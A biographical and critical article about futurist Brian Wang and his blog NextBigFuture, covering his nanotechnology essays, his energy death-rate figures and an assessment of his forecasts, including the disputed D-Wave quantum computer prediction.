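# Brian Wang, founder of NextBigFuture: career, blog, forecasts and commentary

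## Early career, nanotechnology groups and the Lifeboat Foundation

Brian Wang is a Canadian-American futurist, investor and blogger who founded NextBigFuture, a website of short articles on emerging technology. By his own account, he came to futurism from the computer industry, and from the 1990s he took part in groups that promoted, or worried about, an advanced form of nanotechnology. He started a nanotechnology blog in the mid-2000s. He has since expanded to space, energy, medicine and artificial intelligence, and in recent years he has written and broadcast a good deal about Tesla, SpaceX and Elon Musk.

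Most public information about Wang's life before the blog comes from short biographies on the pages of organisations that he joined or spoke to. These share so much wording that they probably have a single author, most likely Wang. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that works to reduce risks to humanity's survival, describes him in *Brian L. Wang, M.B.A* as "a long time futurist" with ties to nanotechnology associations since 1994. The news site Nanotechnology Now printed the same sentence under a list of his predictions in March 2006, and again in a later issue on military uses. A newer text, which ranks NextBigFuture as the number one science news blog, appears in both the Lifeboat Foundation's *Brian Wang*, a note for blog readers, and a speaker sheet from Monte Jade, a technology association that began in Silicon Valley. The sheet also lists Wang as open to speaking and advising engagements,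 which hosts don't usually mention about a guest.

So agreement between these pages is weak evidence. Conference programmes, contents lists, signed articles and dated blog archives are stronger, and they exist for some parts of Wang's early career.

### Education, computing and the Foresight Institute

According to the older biography, Wang has a degree in computer science and an MBA, both from Canadian universities. He had worked in information technology for 20 years and had run his own computer consultancy, with offices in the United States and Canada and some European customers. The biography doesn't name the universities or the company. The 20-year figure was already in the March 2006 printing, which puts the start of his career around 1986. The Lifeboat Foundation page still gives the same figure in the present tense, though it is now out of date.

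According to the biography, Wang has been a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that promotes nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, since 1997, and he helped write its 2003 relaunch plan. The staff page of the website Nanotechnology Now lists its publisher, Brian Lundquist, and its former editor, Rocky Rawstern, as Senior Associates too. Helping to write the plan would be stronger evidence of Wang's standing than the title, but the biography is the only source for it, and for his second place in the Honeywell University Futurist Essay Contest.

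### Molecular nanotechnology and the CRN task force

Wang's early work concerns molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products by precisely placing atoms or molecules. This is more ambitious than nanotechnology in the everyday industrial sense, which covers materials and devices with structures a few billionths of a metre across, such as coatings, composites and sensors.

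Chris Phoenix, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) with Mike Treder to study the social effects of this technology, explained the reasoning in Nanotechnology Now. Tiny computer-controlled mechanisms would repeatedly carry out a few kinds of chemical operation. Because their parts move over very short distances, they could perform many millions of operations a second, and a system could make its own mass in product in hours or minutes. Each mechanism would make very little, so useful output would require enormous arrays working in parallel. Atoms of one type are identical, so two parts built to the same blueprint would match, which is why Phoenix thought the whole process could run automatically.

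A nanofactory is a hypothetical machine that would house these arrays and make large products, including more nanofactories. In Wang's scenario, a first tiny laboratory device builds a system with two devices, those two build four, and a full-sized nanofactory exists within a few months. Less than a month later, millions of nanofactories are making thousands of tons of goods an hour. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and most nanotechnology researchers have turned to more modest goals.

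In the mid-2000s, though, CRN thought preparation was urgent. Foresight and the research organisation Battelle had begun a technical roadmap towards such machines, and Treder and Phoenix told Nanotechnology Now that work on the consequences must not fall behind. In August 2005 they set up a task force. ScienceBlog's *Kurzweil, Others Form Task Force on Nano's Societal Implications* lists its charter members as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the author David Brin, Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. By March 2006 it had more than 60 members on five continents. They were to investigate the effects on society and the environment, separate real dangers from fictional ones and recommend policy. For their first project they wrote essays, each defining a particular concern.

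Wang was a member of the task force. CRN's announcement of the second batch of essays, reproduced in ScienceBlog's *Nanotechnology Expert Analysis* (2006), lists him among the authors. According to his biography, he also moderated the task force's technology group. Neither CRN announcement mentions such groups, but the claim is probably right, because it ran in the same March 2006 issue as the interview with CRN's two founders, who were well placed to object.

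### The nanofactory essay

Wang contributed *Considering Military and Ethical Implications of Nanofactory-Level Nanotechnology*, one of 22 essays published across two issues of *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, a journal that CRN described as peer-reviewed. His essay came out on May 8, 2006. According to the Lifeboat biography, Kurzweil's website published it. The site did carry the essay, along with the rest of the series.

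The essay, which put the first nanofactory five to fifteen years away, begins with the American military lead. Wang wrote that the United States takes about five years and spends billions of dollars to produce one prototype of a new fighter jet. With nanofactories, a prototype would cost little more than its materials, and rival teams could build all their designs and test them against each other. Wang expected militarily important capabilities to improve by a factor of 100 to 1,000,000. Existing arsenals could become obsolete, and because the necessary money and skills were widely available, he saw no guarantee that any particular country would develop the technology first.

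Wang next considered surveillance, using the example of "smart dust", a network of tiny wireless sensors. A sensor cost about five dollars in 2006, and he estimated that ordinary progress in electronics would cut the price to half a cent by 2025, so that one for every American would cost $20 million. (At half a cent each, his 400 million sensors would cost $2 million, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) Nanofactories would then bring a further millionfold improvement, which he divided equally between price and performance. The same money would buy 400 billion much better sensors, around fifty for each person on Earth, enough to record whom people met, what they said, how fast their hearts beat and what they carried. A government or private group could also load the sensors with a toxin and kill exactly the people it chose, which Wang called "super-oppression".

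He also argued that attack would improve faster than defence. Nanofactories could produce billions of 100-kilogram supersonic drones in a few months, several for every person on the opposing side, making genocide cheaper. In space, a crew could stay beside a passing asteroid or comet for months or years and nudge it towards Earth, while the defenders would need a shield that worked against people trying to defeat it. Wang thought the threat of such impacts might be stabilising, since nobody would try to wipe out an enemy who could retaliate that way, but he granted that it would not prevent smaller wars.

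The essay argues that farsighted nations should use the new wealth from nanotechnology to reduce the motives for conflict. If nanotechnology made an economy grow by 24% a year, the country would nearly double its wealth in three years, so attacking a neighbour of equal size to take its goods would make little economic sense.

This is the weakest step, because growth reduces greed as a motive for war but does much less about fear. Wang conceded that other differences between groups would need separate attention. Phoenix, in the same issue of Nanotechnology Now, pointed out that a power whose lead is shrinking has a reason to strike before the lead is gone, and getting richer does not remove that reason. He also expected a nanotechnology arms race to be less stable than the nuclear one, because the weapons would be easy to build, often easy to test in secret, and soon out of date. Wang offered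 little to counter this beyond the hope that better information would prevent miscalculation, though he noted that a weaker side would have good reason to mislead. He also did not explain how farsighted nations would share the wealth, or with whom.

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for an earlier Foresight conference, had already raised the alarm, contrasting the strategic stalemate of nuclear weapons with what self-replicating manufacturing might bring. A few months after Wang, the US Navy officer Vandermolen (2006) warned of "whole new classes of weapons" in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*. Wang mostly added arithmetic, working out the price per sensor and the number of drones per person, and he continued to make such calculations in his later forecasts.

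Wang wrote a second, more guarded article with Patrick Lin, research director of the Nanoethics Group, an organisation that studied the ethics of nanotechnology. They asked what would happen to trade if people could make nearly anything at home, and whether whole industries might disappear and leave their workers without jobs. They were less worried about terrorists for the time being, since conventional or biochemical weapons were easier to get. They acknowledged that some futurists were probably "over-optimistic or over-impressed". Wang's biography lists him on the Nanoethics Group's advisory board, and the joint article makes that plausible.

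*Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in *The New Atlantis*, describes "growing ranks" of policy analysts, advocacy groups, social scientists and "freelance futurists" who had begun to work on the social side of nanotechnology. The label "freelance futurist" fits Wang well, since his career was in computing and his biography lists no laboratory or university post.

### The Lifeboat Foundation

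Eric Klien, who had built and run a web hosting company, founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. Wang is connected with it through a place on an advisory board, a title, and a series of blog posts.

The last line of Wang's Lifeboat Foundation biography lists him as Director of Research and credits him and a "Technology Research Department" with creating a technology news website for the foundation. It gives no dates or duties and doesn't mention pay. A copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* from about October 2006 lists a president, an "International Evangelist", a fundraising director and a director of long-term strategy, but no director of research, so Wang may well have taken the title later. The foundation's newer note on him omits it. Running a news site for a volunteer-minded non-profit is real work, but the title suggests a staff and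 a programme of studies, and there is no sign of either.

Wang's blog posts for the Lifeboat Foundation are the most certain part of the record. The foundation's *About* page for him lists 27, dated from January 21, 2007 to May 2, 2010. He wrote 18 in 2007 and eight in 2008, over a span of about nineteen months, then none in 2009 and one in 2010.

Judging by the titles, eight posts are about asteroids. One is a complaint that the United States would not spend $300 million on locating them, another is about a NASA design for a nuclear deflector, and a third is an argument for inflatable mirrors on spacecraft as the fastest way to move an asteroid. Eight more are about influenza and pandemics, including a field sensor for bird flu and flaws in the US flu control strategy. Five are about nuclear blasts and radiation, including advice on surviving a nearby explosion and a proposal for thin plastic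 domes over cities at $153 million each. The other six range from synthetic life to space habitats. Only one title mentions nanotechnology, the subject that had brought Wang into these circles. Most of the others describe a practical device or measure against a disaster, often with its price.

Wang's seat on the advisory board is weaker evidence of involvement than his 27 posts. The foundation has more than 3,000 people across its boards, including five Nobel laureates, two of whom are now on a memorial board, according to its page *Eric Klien*. Klien says he aims to assemble "the largest collection of the best people he can find". The scientific board alone already had 221 members in October 2006. At least some members join by invitation. *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation*, a notice from the philosopher's own department at the University of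 Gothenburg, records one such invitation. A seat shows that the foundation wanted to use a person's name and that the person agreed. With so many members, it does not show that anyone sought the person's advice or that the person is an authority on catastrophic risk.

There is little outside assessment of the foundation. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy listed it among seven organisations that focus explicitly and broadly on global catastrophic risks, along with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The list was a survey of who worked in the field, and Open Philanthropy wrote in the same review that it had no strong understanding of the organisations' track records.

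### Conferences and talks

Wang's best-documented early talk was on "Economics in a new era", at CRN's first conference, held in Tucson, Arizona, on September 10–12, 2007. Nanowerk's *CRN nanotechnology conference presentations online* (2007) lists his slides among eleven presentations, alongside those of Ralph Merkle on building with single molecules, Jim Von Ehr of Zyvex on atomically precise manufacturing and J. Storrs Hall on what a nanofactory could make. IEET's *CRNano Conference Presentations* (2007) also lists the talk. Both notices are based on information from CRN, so they count as a single confirmation, though one from the organiser, which had also made the slides free for anyone to download. The programme gives Wang's affiliation as "Advanced Nano", the name of his blog at the time, and not as Lifeboat, for which he had been writing for eight months.

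The evidence for later years is mixed. An undated sheet from Monte Jade, which Chinese-American professionals started in 1989 to link technology people and companies on both sides of the Pacific, lists Wang as a current board member of its western branch. This is safe to accept, since an association knows who sits on its own board. According to the same sheet, he speaks frequently at companies, at TEDx events and at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation, and advises Hong Kong on innovation strategy. These claims are less certain because the sheet gives no titles, dates or host names for them, and Wang very likely supplied the text.

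## How NextBigFuture grew and how widely it was read

### From nanotechnology to everything else

Wang named his first blog "advanced nanotechnology" and ran it on Blogspot, Google's free blogging service. Its earliest posts suggest that he started it in 2005 or 2006. Nanotechnology Now's directory *Chat Sites, Forums, Bulletin Boards and Blogs* still lists it under that name. According to the entry, the blog covered three routes to molecularly precise manufacturing: improving on biological molecules, assembling diamond-like structures with the tips of scanning probe microscopes, and machining ever smaller and more precise tools.

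Wang renamed his blog between September 2007, when he spoke at CRN's conference under the name "Advanced Nano", and the end of 2008. An episode of the podcast The Future And You, dated December 10, 2008, gives the blog's name as NextBigFuture and describes Wang as a featured blogger on Ray Kurzweil's site and on Michael Anissimov's Accelerating Future. Wang's announcement of the move doesn't narrow the range, because the archived copy is undated and shows a hosting address where the new domain name should be. The web addresses of posts from 2008 don't help either, because a blog that moves normally takes its old posts with it.

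Meanwhile, Wang wrote a column for Nanotechnology Now, publishing thirteen pieces between June 21, 2007 and February 5, 2010. All list his affiliation as "Z1 Consulting", probably the computer consultancy that his biography leaves unnamed. Most cover nearer-term work, such as DNA boxes that open in response to a molecular key, or carbon nanotubes as a light replacement for copper wiring in aircraft. In August 2008, under a headline beginning with "Finally", Wang reported that the physicist Philip Moriarty had received $3 million in the UK to test whether a machine could build diamond structures by placing atoms mechanically. News of that kind was rare, so a blog that only tracked progress towards nanofactories would have had little to publish.

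NextBigFuture expanded to cover nuclear energy, quantum computing, life extension, space and artificial intelligence. A mid-2011 profile on the website World Transformed lists the writing Wang thought worth highlighting, and little of it is about nanotechnology. One series, "Mundane Singularity", collects technologies that could transform the world without molecular nanotechnology, human-level AI or nuclear fusion, which he considered more controversial. Another idea was a "nuclear cannon", which would explode an existing bomb at the bottom of a deep hole to launch a huge cargo into space, supposedly without releasing radiation or breaking a treaty.

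### Five or six articles a day

The same profile credits Wang with some 8,000 articles by mid-2011, or about four a day since the blog began. The site later reported that it had grown from 13,000 articles to almost 15,000 in just under a year, a rate of five or six a day. Those two counts have no firm dates, but if Wang kept up the faster pace from mid-2011, he would have passed 13,000 around the end of 2013 and approached 15,000 a year later. A more recent count is over 27,000.

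At that speed a post has to be short. Wang typically takes an announcement, pulls out the numbers and adds a line or two on what they could mean. His February 2009 column on waterproof "nanosand" shows the method and its risks. The sand, buried in plastic sheets under the topsoil, would stop irrigation water from draining away and cut losses by 75%. Wang wrote that a factory was making 3,000 tons a day, that a ton would probably cover ten square metres, and that four days' output would cover a square kilometre. By his own figures, a square kilometre needs 100,000 tons, which would take about 33 days to make. He also suggested that the product could save millions of lives and make water wars less likely.

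The format had changed little by April 2025. Headlines from that month, alongside NextBigFuture's *Link11 brings three brands together on one platform with new branding* (2025), include one for a short item on Claybrook, an experimental Google model that was good at web design. Two others are about a satellite carrying a "propellantless drive", an engine meant to produce thrust without expelling anything. Most physicists think such an engine is impossible because it would violate the conservation of momentum. Wang reported in his headline that the satellite's orbit was decaying more slowly.

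Wang did not write everything on the site. Sander Olson contributed interviews, and the Link11 item is a press release from CyberNewsWire, a distributor of corporate announcements, as is an April 28 item about a court case against an executive of a company selling private internet connections. Wang's own output is therefore somewhat smaller than the article counts, which include everything the site published.

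### Readers, rankings and ratings

The traffic figures come from the site itself, and most count page views, so a single reader can account for many. In 2011 the World Transformed profile put the total at over a million a month, including articles read through RSS feeds. Total page views rose from 30 million to 40 million while the archive grew from 13,000 to almost 15,000 articles, an average of somewhat under 900,000 views a month. Later totals range from 75 million to 87 million. Across 27,000 articles, 87 million views would average about 3,200 each, which is respectable for a specialist blog but small for a news organisation.

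Wang's biographies claim a larger readership of nearly a million a month, and the site has also claimed over 4 million readers a year. These figures can both be true, because someone who visits every month counts once in each of the twelve monthly totals but only once in the annual total. A million readers a month and four million a year would mean that the average reader visited in three different months. Traffic software also usually counts browsers rather than people, so someone with a phone and a laptop may appear as two readers.

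The claim of a million monthly readers is harder to reconcile with the page views. In the year when the site gained 10 million views, a million monthly readers would have loaded less than one page each a month on average. Either the claim describes a busier period or someone reported page views as readers. The second seems more likely, because the 2011 profile gives nearly the same number for page views.

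The claim to be the "#1 Science News Blog" relied on Alexa, an Amazon company that ranked websites by traffic, which it estimated largely from the browsing of people who had installed its extension. First place meant that NextBigFuture drew more traffic in this sample than the other sites in its category. The ranking did not measure accuracy, and its value depended on which sites Alexa included. A category for science news blogs could easily leave out the science pages of large newspapers.

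Alexa closed the service on May 1, 2022, according to its *End of Service Notice* (2022), though the browser extension was due to keep showing ranks until that December. TechRadar's *Amazon kills off Alexa Internet and it’s the right thing to do* pointed to competition from newer traffic-measuring companies and Amazon's voice assistant of the same name. Nobody can now update or check the ranking, so "is ranked #1" should at least be in the past tense. The 2011 profile makes a more modest claim, that the blog was among the top five science sites on Technorati, a search engine that ranked blogs mainly by how many others linked to them.

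Media Bias/Fact Check's *Daily Source Bias Check* (2023) classes NextBigFuture as "Pro-Science", with high factual reporting and high credibility, and cites proper sourcing and a clean fact-check record. It also rates the site's traffic as "medium". The "Pro-Science" category is for outlets that respect the consensus of experts in a field, which is hard to reconcile with NextBigFuture's regular reports on a propellantless drive. The site can also keep a clean record more easily because fact-checkers seldom examine posts about satellites or nanotubes.

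Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues argue in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* that the site's rating method falls short of basic academic standards and that many researchers misdescribe it. Media Bias/Fact Check acknowledges some of these limits in *We are proud to be 100% Independent and 100% Human-Driven*, where it tells researchers not to treat it as a conventional fact-checking organisation or a peer-reviewed journal. Its favourable rating of NextBigFuture is one outside reviewer's opinion, and there are few others.

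### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Citations are a better guide to influence than traffic, and Wang's most cited work is probably *Comparing deaths/TWh for all energy sources*, which he wrote in 2008 and updated in March 2011. It compares how many people die for each terawatt-hour of energy from coal, oil, wind, nuclear power and other sources. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. This measure lets readers compare sources that kill people steadily and invisibly with sources that kill in rare disasters.

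Wang calculated coal's death rate by dividing about a million deaths a year, which the World Health Organization and others attributed to air pollution from coal, by the 6,200 terawatt-hours of electricity that coal generated. He got 161 deaths per terawatt-hour. The same calculation gave 278 for China, based on 500,000 deaths, and 15 for the United States, based on 30,000.

For nuclear power, Wang used the World Health Organization's 2005 study of Chernobyl, which found about 50 deaths up to then and a possible 4,000 later. He divided the total by the 112,000 terawatt-hours he expected the world's reactors to generate between 1985 and 2030, which gave just under 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour. His figure for hydropower was 0.10 in Europe but 1.4 worldwide, mostly because of the 1975 collapse of China's Banqiao dam, for which he counted 171,000 deaths. His figures for oil, gas and wind were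 36, 4 and 0.15.

Wang had the most trouble with rooftop solar. He found no count of deaths among solar installers, so he estimated one from ordinary roofing. Americans did about nine million roofing jobs a year, with some 300 fatal falls. The world had about 1.5 million homes with solar roofs, a sixth as many, so he assumed 50 deaths. Those roofs generated about 4 terawatt-hours a year. Over a 15-year life that is 0.83 deaths per terawatt-hour, and if the panels last twice as long, the rate halves. Wang put 0.44 in his table, although half of 0.83 is closer to 0.42. He later decided that only 100 to 150 of the falls were comparable, which should have at least halved the figure again, but he did not change the table.

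Some readers objected that a fall from a roof has nothing to do with solar power. Wang replied that, by the same reasoning, a death in a coal mine would have nothing to do with coal power, since the coal had not yet reached the power station. That is a good reply, but it also applies to the other rows of his table. The nuclear figure includes only deaths from Chernobyl and omits anyone who died building a reactor or mining uranium, even though the solar figure includes only installation deaths.

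In the 2011 update Wang corrected a bigger mistake. His million coal deaths included those from heating and cooking pollution, but he had divided them by electricity alone. He lowered the world figure to 100 for all uses of coal and 60 for electricity, and the Chinese figure to 170 and 90. He also estimated that filters that catch at least 99% of the soot and dust would cost about $20 billion for all of China's coal plants, far less than capturing their carbon dioxide.

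### Who used the figures

The uncorrected version had already spread. In March 2011, with the Fukushima accident in the news, *The triumph of coal marketing*, by the marketing writer Seth Godin (2011), charted the data and said that coal kills 4,000 people for every one killed by nuclear power. That ratio is the uncorrected coal figure, 161, divided by the nuclear figure, 0.04. Wang's corrected figure for coal electricity gives a ratio of 1,500.

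Godin was writing about how vivid stories beat statistics, and he linked to the numbers without naming Wang. On March 24 the environmental magazine Grist ran the chart as *Deaths from nuclear vs. oil vs. coal* (2011) and credited it to Godin. Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish, did much the same that day in *Chart Of The Day* (2011). Wang's calculation reached far more people this way than it had through his own site, mostly without his name and with the mistake still in it. The Australian solar company Energy Matters did name NextBigFuture when it reprinted the old figures in *The World’s Deadliest Energy Sources*, and warned that they were "by no means a scientific study" and had many gaps.

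The numbers also appeared in a nuclear engineering journal, in the table *Mortality rates (deaths per TWh) from energy sources* (2015). It matches Wang's corrected list for coal worldwide (100), American coal (15), oil (36), gas (4), wind (0.15), hydropower (1.4) and nuclear power (0.04). Another researcher could have arrived at some of these independently, but is very unlikely to have arrived at the table's 0.44 for rooftop solar, which depends on Wang's guess about roofers and his mistake in halving it. The figures may have come from Wang at second hand, and a few entries differ from his, including 160 for Chinese coal and 24 for biomass, which is twice Wang's figure.

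NextBigFuture also lists Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, among those who have cited Wang. The site's own claim is the only evidence for this, whereas a post, a link and a matching number support the claim about Godin.

### How the figures have held up

Many people now take such figures from Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford. In January 2026, for example, ethmarks, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, quoted its figures for the low-carbon sources. The website's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) takes its rates for fossil fuels from a 2007 paper by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, and those for wind and solar from an accident database that Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues published in 2016. It estimates the rates for hydropower and nuclear power itself, using the death tolls of Chernobyl and Fukushima for nuclear. Statista's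 *Death rate worldwide by energy source* gives 25 deaths per TWh for coal and 33 for brown coal, a dirtier kind.

| Deaths per terawatt-hour | Wang, original | Wang, corrected | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal electricity, world | 161 | 60 | 25 to 33 |
| Solar | 0.44 (rooftop) | 0.44 (rooftop) | 0.02 |
| Wind | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Wang was right about the main point, that coal is hundreds of times deadlier than nuclear power (about 800 times, by the later figures). His coal figure may also be less inflated than it looks, because Markandya and Wilkinson studied Europe, where power stations are cleaner and people are healthier on average than in much of the world. Still, their paper, published in *The Lancet* the year before Wang wrote, would have given him a peer-reviewed death rate for coal electricity without the mismatch he had to correct in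 2011.

His claim that rooftop solar is several times more dangerous than nuclear power has held up less well. Newer figures put solar slightly lower, at 0.02 compared with 0.03 for nuclear, though the gap is too small to mean much. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer solar figure also covers solar farms on the ground, and an accident database can miss a worker who falls off a house. Even so, a count of recorded accidents is better evidence than his estimate, which relied on the death rate for roofers.

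The most common suspicion is that Wang understated the deaths from nuclear power. *Power sources and deaths and disease, and getting the prices right*, a blog post responding to Godin's chart, objects that the chart's source used epidemiological estimates for coal but attributed only about 50 deaths to nuclear power. The post's guess is that treating radiation the same way would raise the toll by one to three orders of magnitude, to between 500 and 50,000. Wang had in fact included the World Health Organization's projection of 4,000 deaths, which is within that range. That projection covered only the most heavily exposed groups, though, and estimates for the whole of Europe are higher. Even 50,000 deaths would raise the nuclear death rate only to about 0.45, which is level with Wang's figure for rooftop solar and less than a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for coal.

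## Forecasts that can be checked against what happened

### The 2006 predictions

In March 2006, two months before his nanofactory essay came out, Wang published a list of 156 predictions. They range from gecko-style suits for climbing walls to solar power collection on a vast scale after 2050. Most are a single line followed by a range of years, with no probability and no definition of terms. Nanotechnology Now printed the whole list. Six of the predictions, all with clear dates and from different fields, turned out as follows:

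| Prediction | Wang's dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-petaflop computer (ten million billion calculations a second) | 2012–2013 | Right, slightly early: Japan's K computer reached this speed in late 2011 |
| Solar power becomes the cheapest form of energy | 2015–2020 | About right for electricity from new plants in much of the world |
| Suborbital space tourism | 2007–2015 | Late: the first paying passenger flew in July 2021 |
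| People regrow lost limbs within months | 2010–2015 | Has not happened |
| First tool for building diamond structures atom by atom | 2007–2008 | Missed |
| Microsoft declares bankruptcy | 2015–2020 | Wrong: it was worth over $1 trillion by the end of the period |

The two successes continued trends that were already decades old in 2006, with supercomputers getting faster and solar panels getting cheaper. Regrown limbs and the diamond tool both needed a scientific breakthrough.

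In notes under the list, Wang said he chose by looking at where money and researchers were going, what physics allowed, how big the benefit would be and who would resist. He reasonably had more confidence in results that engineers could reach by several routes, such as faster data transmission, which could come from better wireless, more optical fibre, television cable or more efficient software. He expected wireless connections of 50 to 1,000 megabits a second in 2009–2012. The first 4G networks opened in December 2009 and could in principle reach 100 megabits a second.

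His case for human enhancement was weaker. Millions of people already paid for cosmetic surgery or took steroids despite the risks, so he expected a market for gene therapy that made healthy people stronger. He was probably right about the demand, but that didn't mean the treatments would work, and the therapies he expected in 2008–2014 did not arrive. He also called two ways of propelling spacecraft with plasma and magnetic fields "good bets" and expected both in 2008–2012, but nobody has flown either.

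Some entries have open-ended dates that no outcome can contradict. Under "wildcards", Wang dated room-temperature superconductors "2007+" and a breakthrough in faster-than-light travel "2020+". Other entries are hard to reconcile with each other. He predicted that life expectancy would double by 2025 at the latest, which for Americans would have meant adding about 78 years in under two decades, or four years of life every year. Yet he also predicted that people over 65 would start gaining more than one year of life expectancy per year only in the 2040s.

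Wang reviewed the list in his column in September 2007, after eighteen months. He counted 15 predictions that had come true, were partly true or were "coming true", and said that most of the others were probably many years away. "Coming true" is a loose standard, because a trend can move towards an outcome for years without reaching it, and because it ignores the date, which is often the hard part of a forecast. The review could also record successes but hardly any failures, because only one prediction, a US war with Iran in 2007, had to happen by the end of that year.

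By mid-2011, Wang's profile on World Transformed made a larger claim, describing many of his predictions for five years or less as accurate. Sixteen of his date ranges ended by the close of 2011, and at least seven of those predictions were clear misses: three successive steps towards building diamond structures atom by atom, a computer memory made of carbon nanotubes, a war with Iran, a war with Syria, and an attack on Saudi oil facilities that would push oil above $10 a gallon. Wang listed the last three as wildcards and may have meant them only as possibilities. Excluding them leaves four clear misses in thirteen. One clear success was the solar sail, which Japan's IKAROS spacecraft demonstrated in 2010. Several other predictions, such as free voice calls becoming "dominant", are open to interpretation, so "many" is defensible only if the vague ones are read generously.

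### Long Bets prediction 266

Wang's most precise forecast is prediction 266 on Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation site where people register dated public predictions that others may bet against. In 2006 he predicted that, by December 31, 2010, someone would sell a quantum computer with over 100 qubits of processing capability or offer the use of one as a commercial service. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit and can be in a combination of 0 and 1. The deadline fell in the earliest year of the 2010–2014 range he had given for 100 qubits in his list for Nanotechnology Now.

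The prediction was bold, since 78% of 700 fellows of the engineering association IEEE had expected no commercial quantum computer within 50 years, according to Wang (2015). As the deadline approached, the Long Now Foundation's *The Qubits Entangle* reported that researchers had entangled (linked into a single joint state) at most 12 qubits. It described the prediction as good but "just a few years off".

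There is no sign that anyone bet against Wang. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* notes that registering a prediction costs $50 and may never attract a challenger. *Long Bets in 02010* (Alexander Rose, 2009) listed Wang's entry under predictions, not bets, with one year to go. The foundation settles a bet if the two sides can't agree, but it makes no official ruling on predictions, so the success of prediction 266 is Wang's own verdict. The foundation also doesn't seem to have screened predictions closely, since the same list includes a forecast that laser-fired power stations would replace all others within five years.

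In late May 2011 the Canadian company D-Wave Systems announced that it had sold a 128-qubit machine, D-Wave One, to the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Wang first wrote that his prediction had missed by about half a year, but he counted it as a success after Geordie Rose, D-Wave's co-founder, wrote that the $10 million deal had closed in November 2010.

The date depends on the seller's word, and it does not quite fit two other details. Merali's *First Commercial Quantum Computer Is Sold* (2011) reports that, according to a Lockheed spokesman, the company spent a year reviewing the machine before buying it. A reader's comment under Aaronson's *Quantum computing in the newz* (2012) cites a University of Southern California publication for the claim that the physicist Daniel Lidar persuaded someone at Lockheed to look at the machine in 2010. A year-long review that began in 2010 could not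 have ended that November. But "a year" may be a round number, and Rose was in a position to know when his company made its first sale.

### Was it a quantum computer?

The larger dispute is about what kind of machine D-Wave One was. A general-purpose quantum computer applies a series of operations to its qubits and can in principle run any quantum algorithm, including Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers. D-Wave One was a quantum annealer, a special-purpose device for optimisation problems. Users set magnetic fields so that the lowest-energy arrangement of the qubits represented the best answer to their problem, and the machine was designed to settle into that arrangement.

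Many researchers already distrusted D-Wave. In 2007 it had demonstrated a 16-qubit device that apparently solved a Sudoku, and the mathematician Greg Kuperberg objected, in another comment on Scott Aaronson's post, that a Sudoku doesn't fit into 16 qubits. D-Wave had better evidence by the time it announced the Lockheed sale. Earlier that month it had published a paper in *Nature* on one of the eight-qubit cells that made up its chip. Heat can also switch such qubits from one state to another, but only at temperatures more than 45 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, and the cell worked at lower temperatures. Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT and D-Wave's best-known critic, told Merali that there was "an enormous gap" between this result and a 128-qubit chip that beats an ordinary computer at something interesting.

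Aaronson gave three reasons for doubt in October 2012. First, D-Wave had not demonstrated entanglement between even two qubits, and without entanglement nobody could explain how the machine would gain any quantum speed. Second, beating one particular classical program proved little, since D-Wave had put about $100 million and ten years into hardware for a single type of problem, and good engineering might explain the result. Third, an annealer that loses its quantum behaviour still works as a machine for simulated annealing, an ordinary method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the answer worse. Shor's algorithm would produce garbage in the same situation, so correct answers from it would be much stronger evidence of quantum behaviour.

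Lidar, whose team was testing Lockheed's machine, replied in the comments that there was "virtually no doubt" that it could generate entanglement, but that its design made this hard to measure. He also pointed out that users could program it for a broad class of optimisation problems. By his count, 108 of the 128 qubits worked, which met Wang's threshold of "over 100". But the qubits did not always work well. Another commenter quoted a protein-folding experiment that used 81 qubits and got the right answer in 13 of 10,000 measurements.

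In *My visit to D-Wave*, Aaronson accepted that the machine did something. He withdrew an old remark that its 16-bit predecessor was no more useful for computing than a roast-beef sandwich, and asked instead whether the new machine was ever more useful than a laptop. For a while it seemed not to be, as he reported in *D-Wave* that simulated annealing programs on a standard laptop had beaten it at its own problem.

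Wang replied that the *Nature* paper had proved that the eight-qubit cells were quantum, and that dozens of later papers had shown that D-Wave's annealers used quantum resources. He was largely right on that point, and in 2014 D-Wave's researchers and others published evidence of entanglement among up to eight qubits. The machine's speed advantage over a laptop remained in dispute. In December 2015 a Google team reported that a newer D-Wave machine was 100 million times faster than an ordinary chip on certain problems. Aaronson, in *Google, D-Wave, and the case of the factor-10^8 speedup for WHAT?*, rejected the popular conclusion that this settled the matter. Google had compared the machine with particular classical methods, and other classical methods could keep up with it.

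But Wang predicted only that a quantum computer with over 100 qubits would be sold, not how fast it would be. If a quantum annealer counts as a quantum computer and Rose's date is correct, he was right. If it has to be a general-purpose machine, he was wrong by almost eleven years. In March 2017, users of the forecasting site Metaculus were still forecasting an answer to *When will the first 49+ qubit universal quantum computer be constructed?* (2017), and IBM did not unveil its 127-qubit processor until November 2021. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) describes devices of over 100 qubits from both IBM and Google.

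The same choice decides whether another forecast on the 2006 list, 1,000 qubits in 2015–2020, came true. D-Wave had an annealer of that size in 2015, while IBM's first general-purpose chip with over 1,000 qubits came in December 2023. If the IEEE fellows had a general-purpose machine in mind, which seems likely, Wang did not beat them at the same question.

NextBigFuture has nonetheless described the prediction on its About page as "highly precise" and correct, without mentioning the dispute. The wording specifies the number, the date and the sale, but not what counts as a quantum computer.

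### Nanofactories before human-level AI

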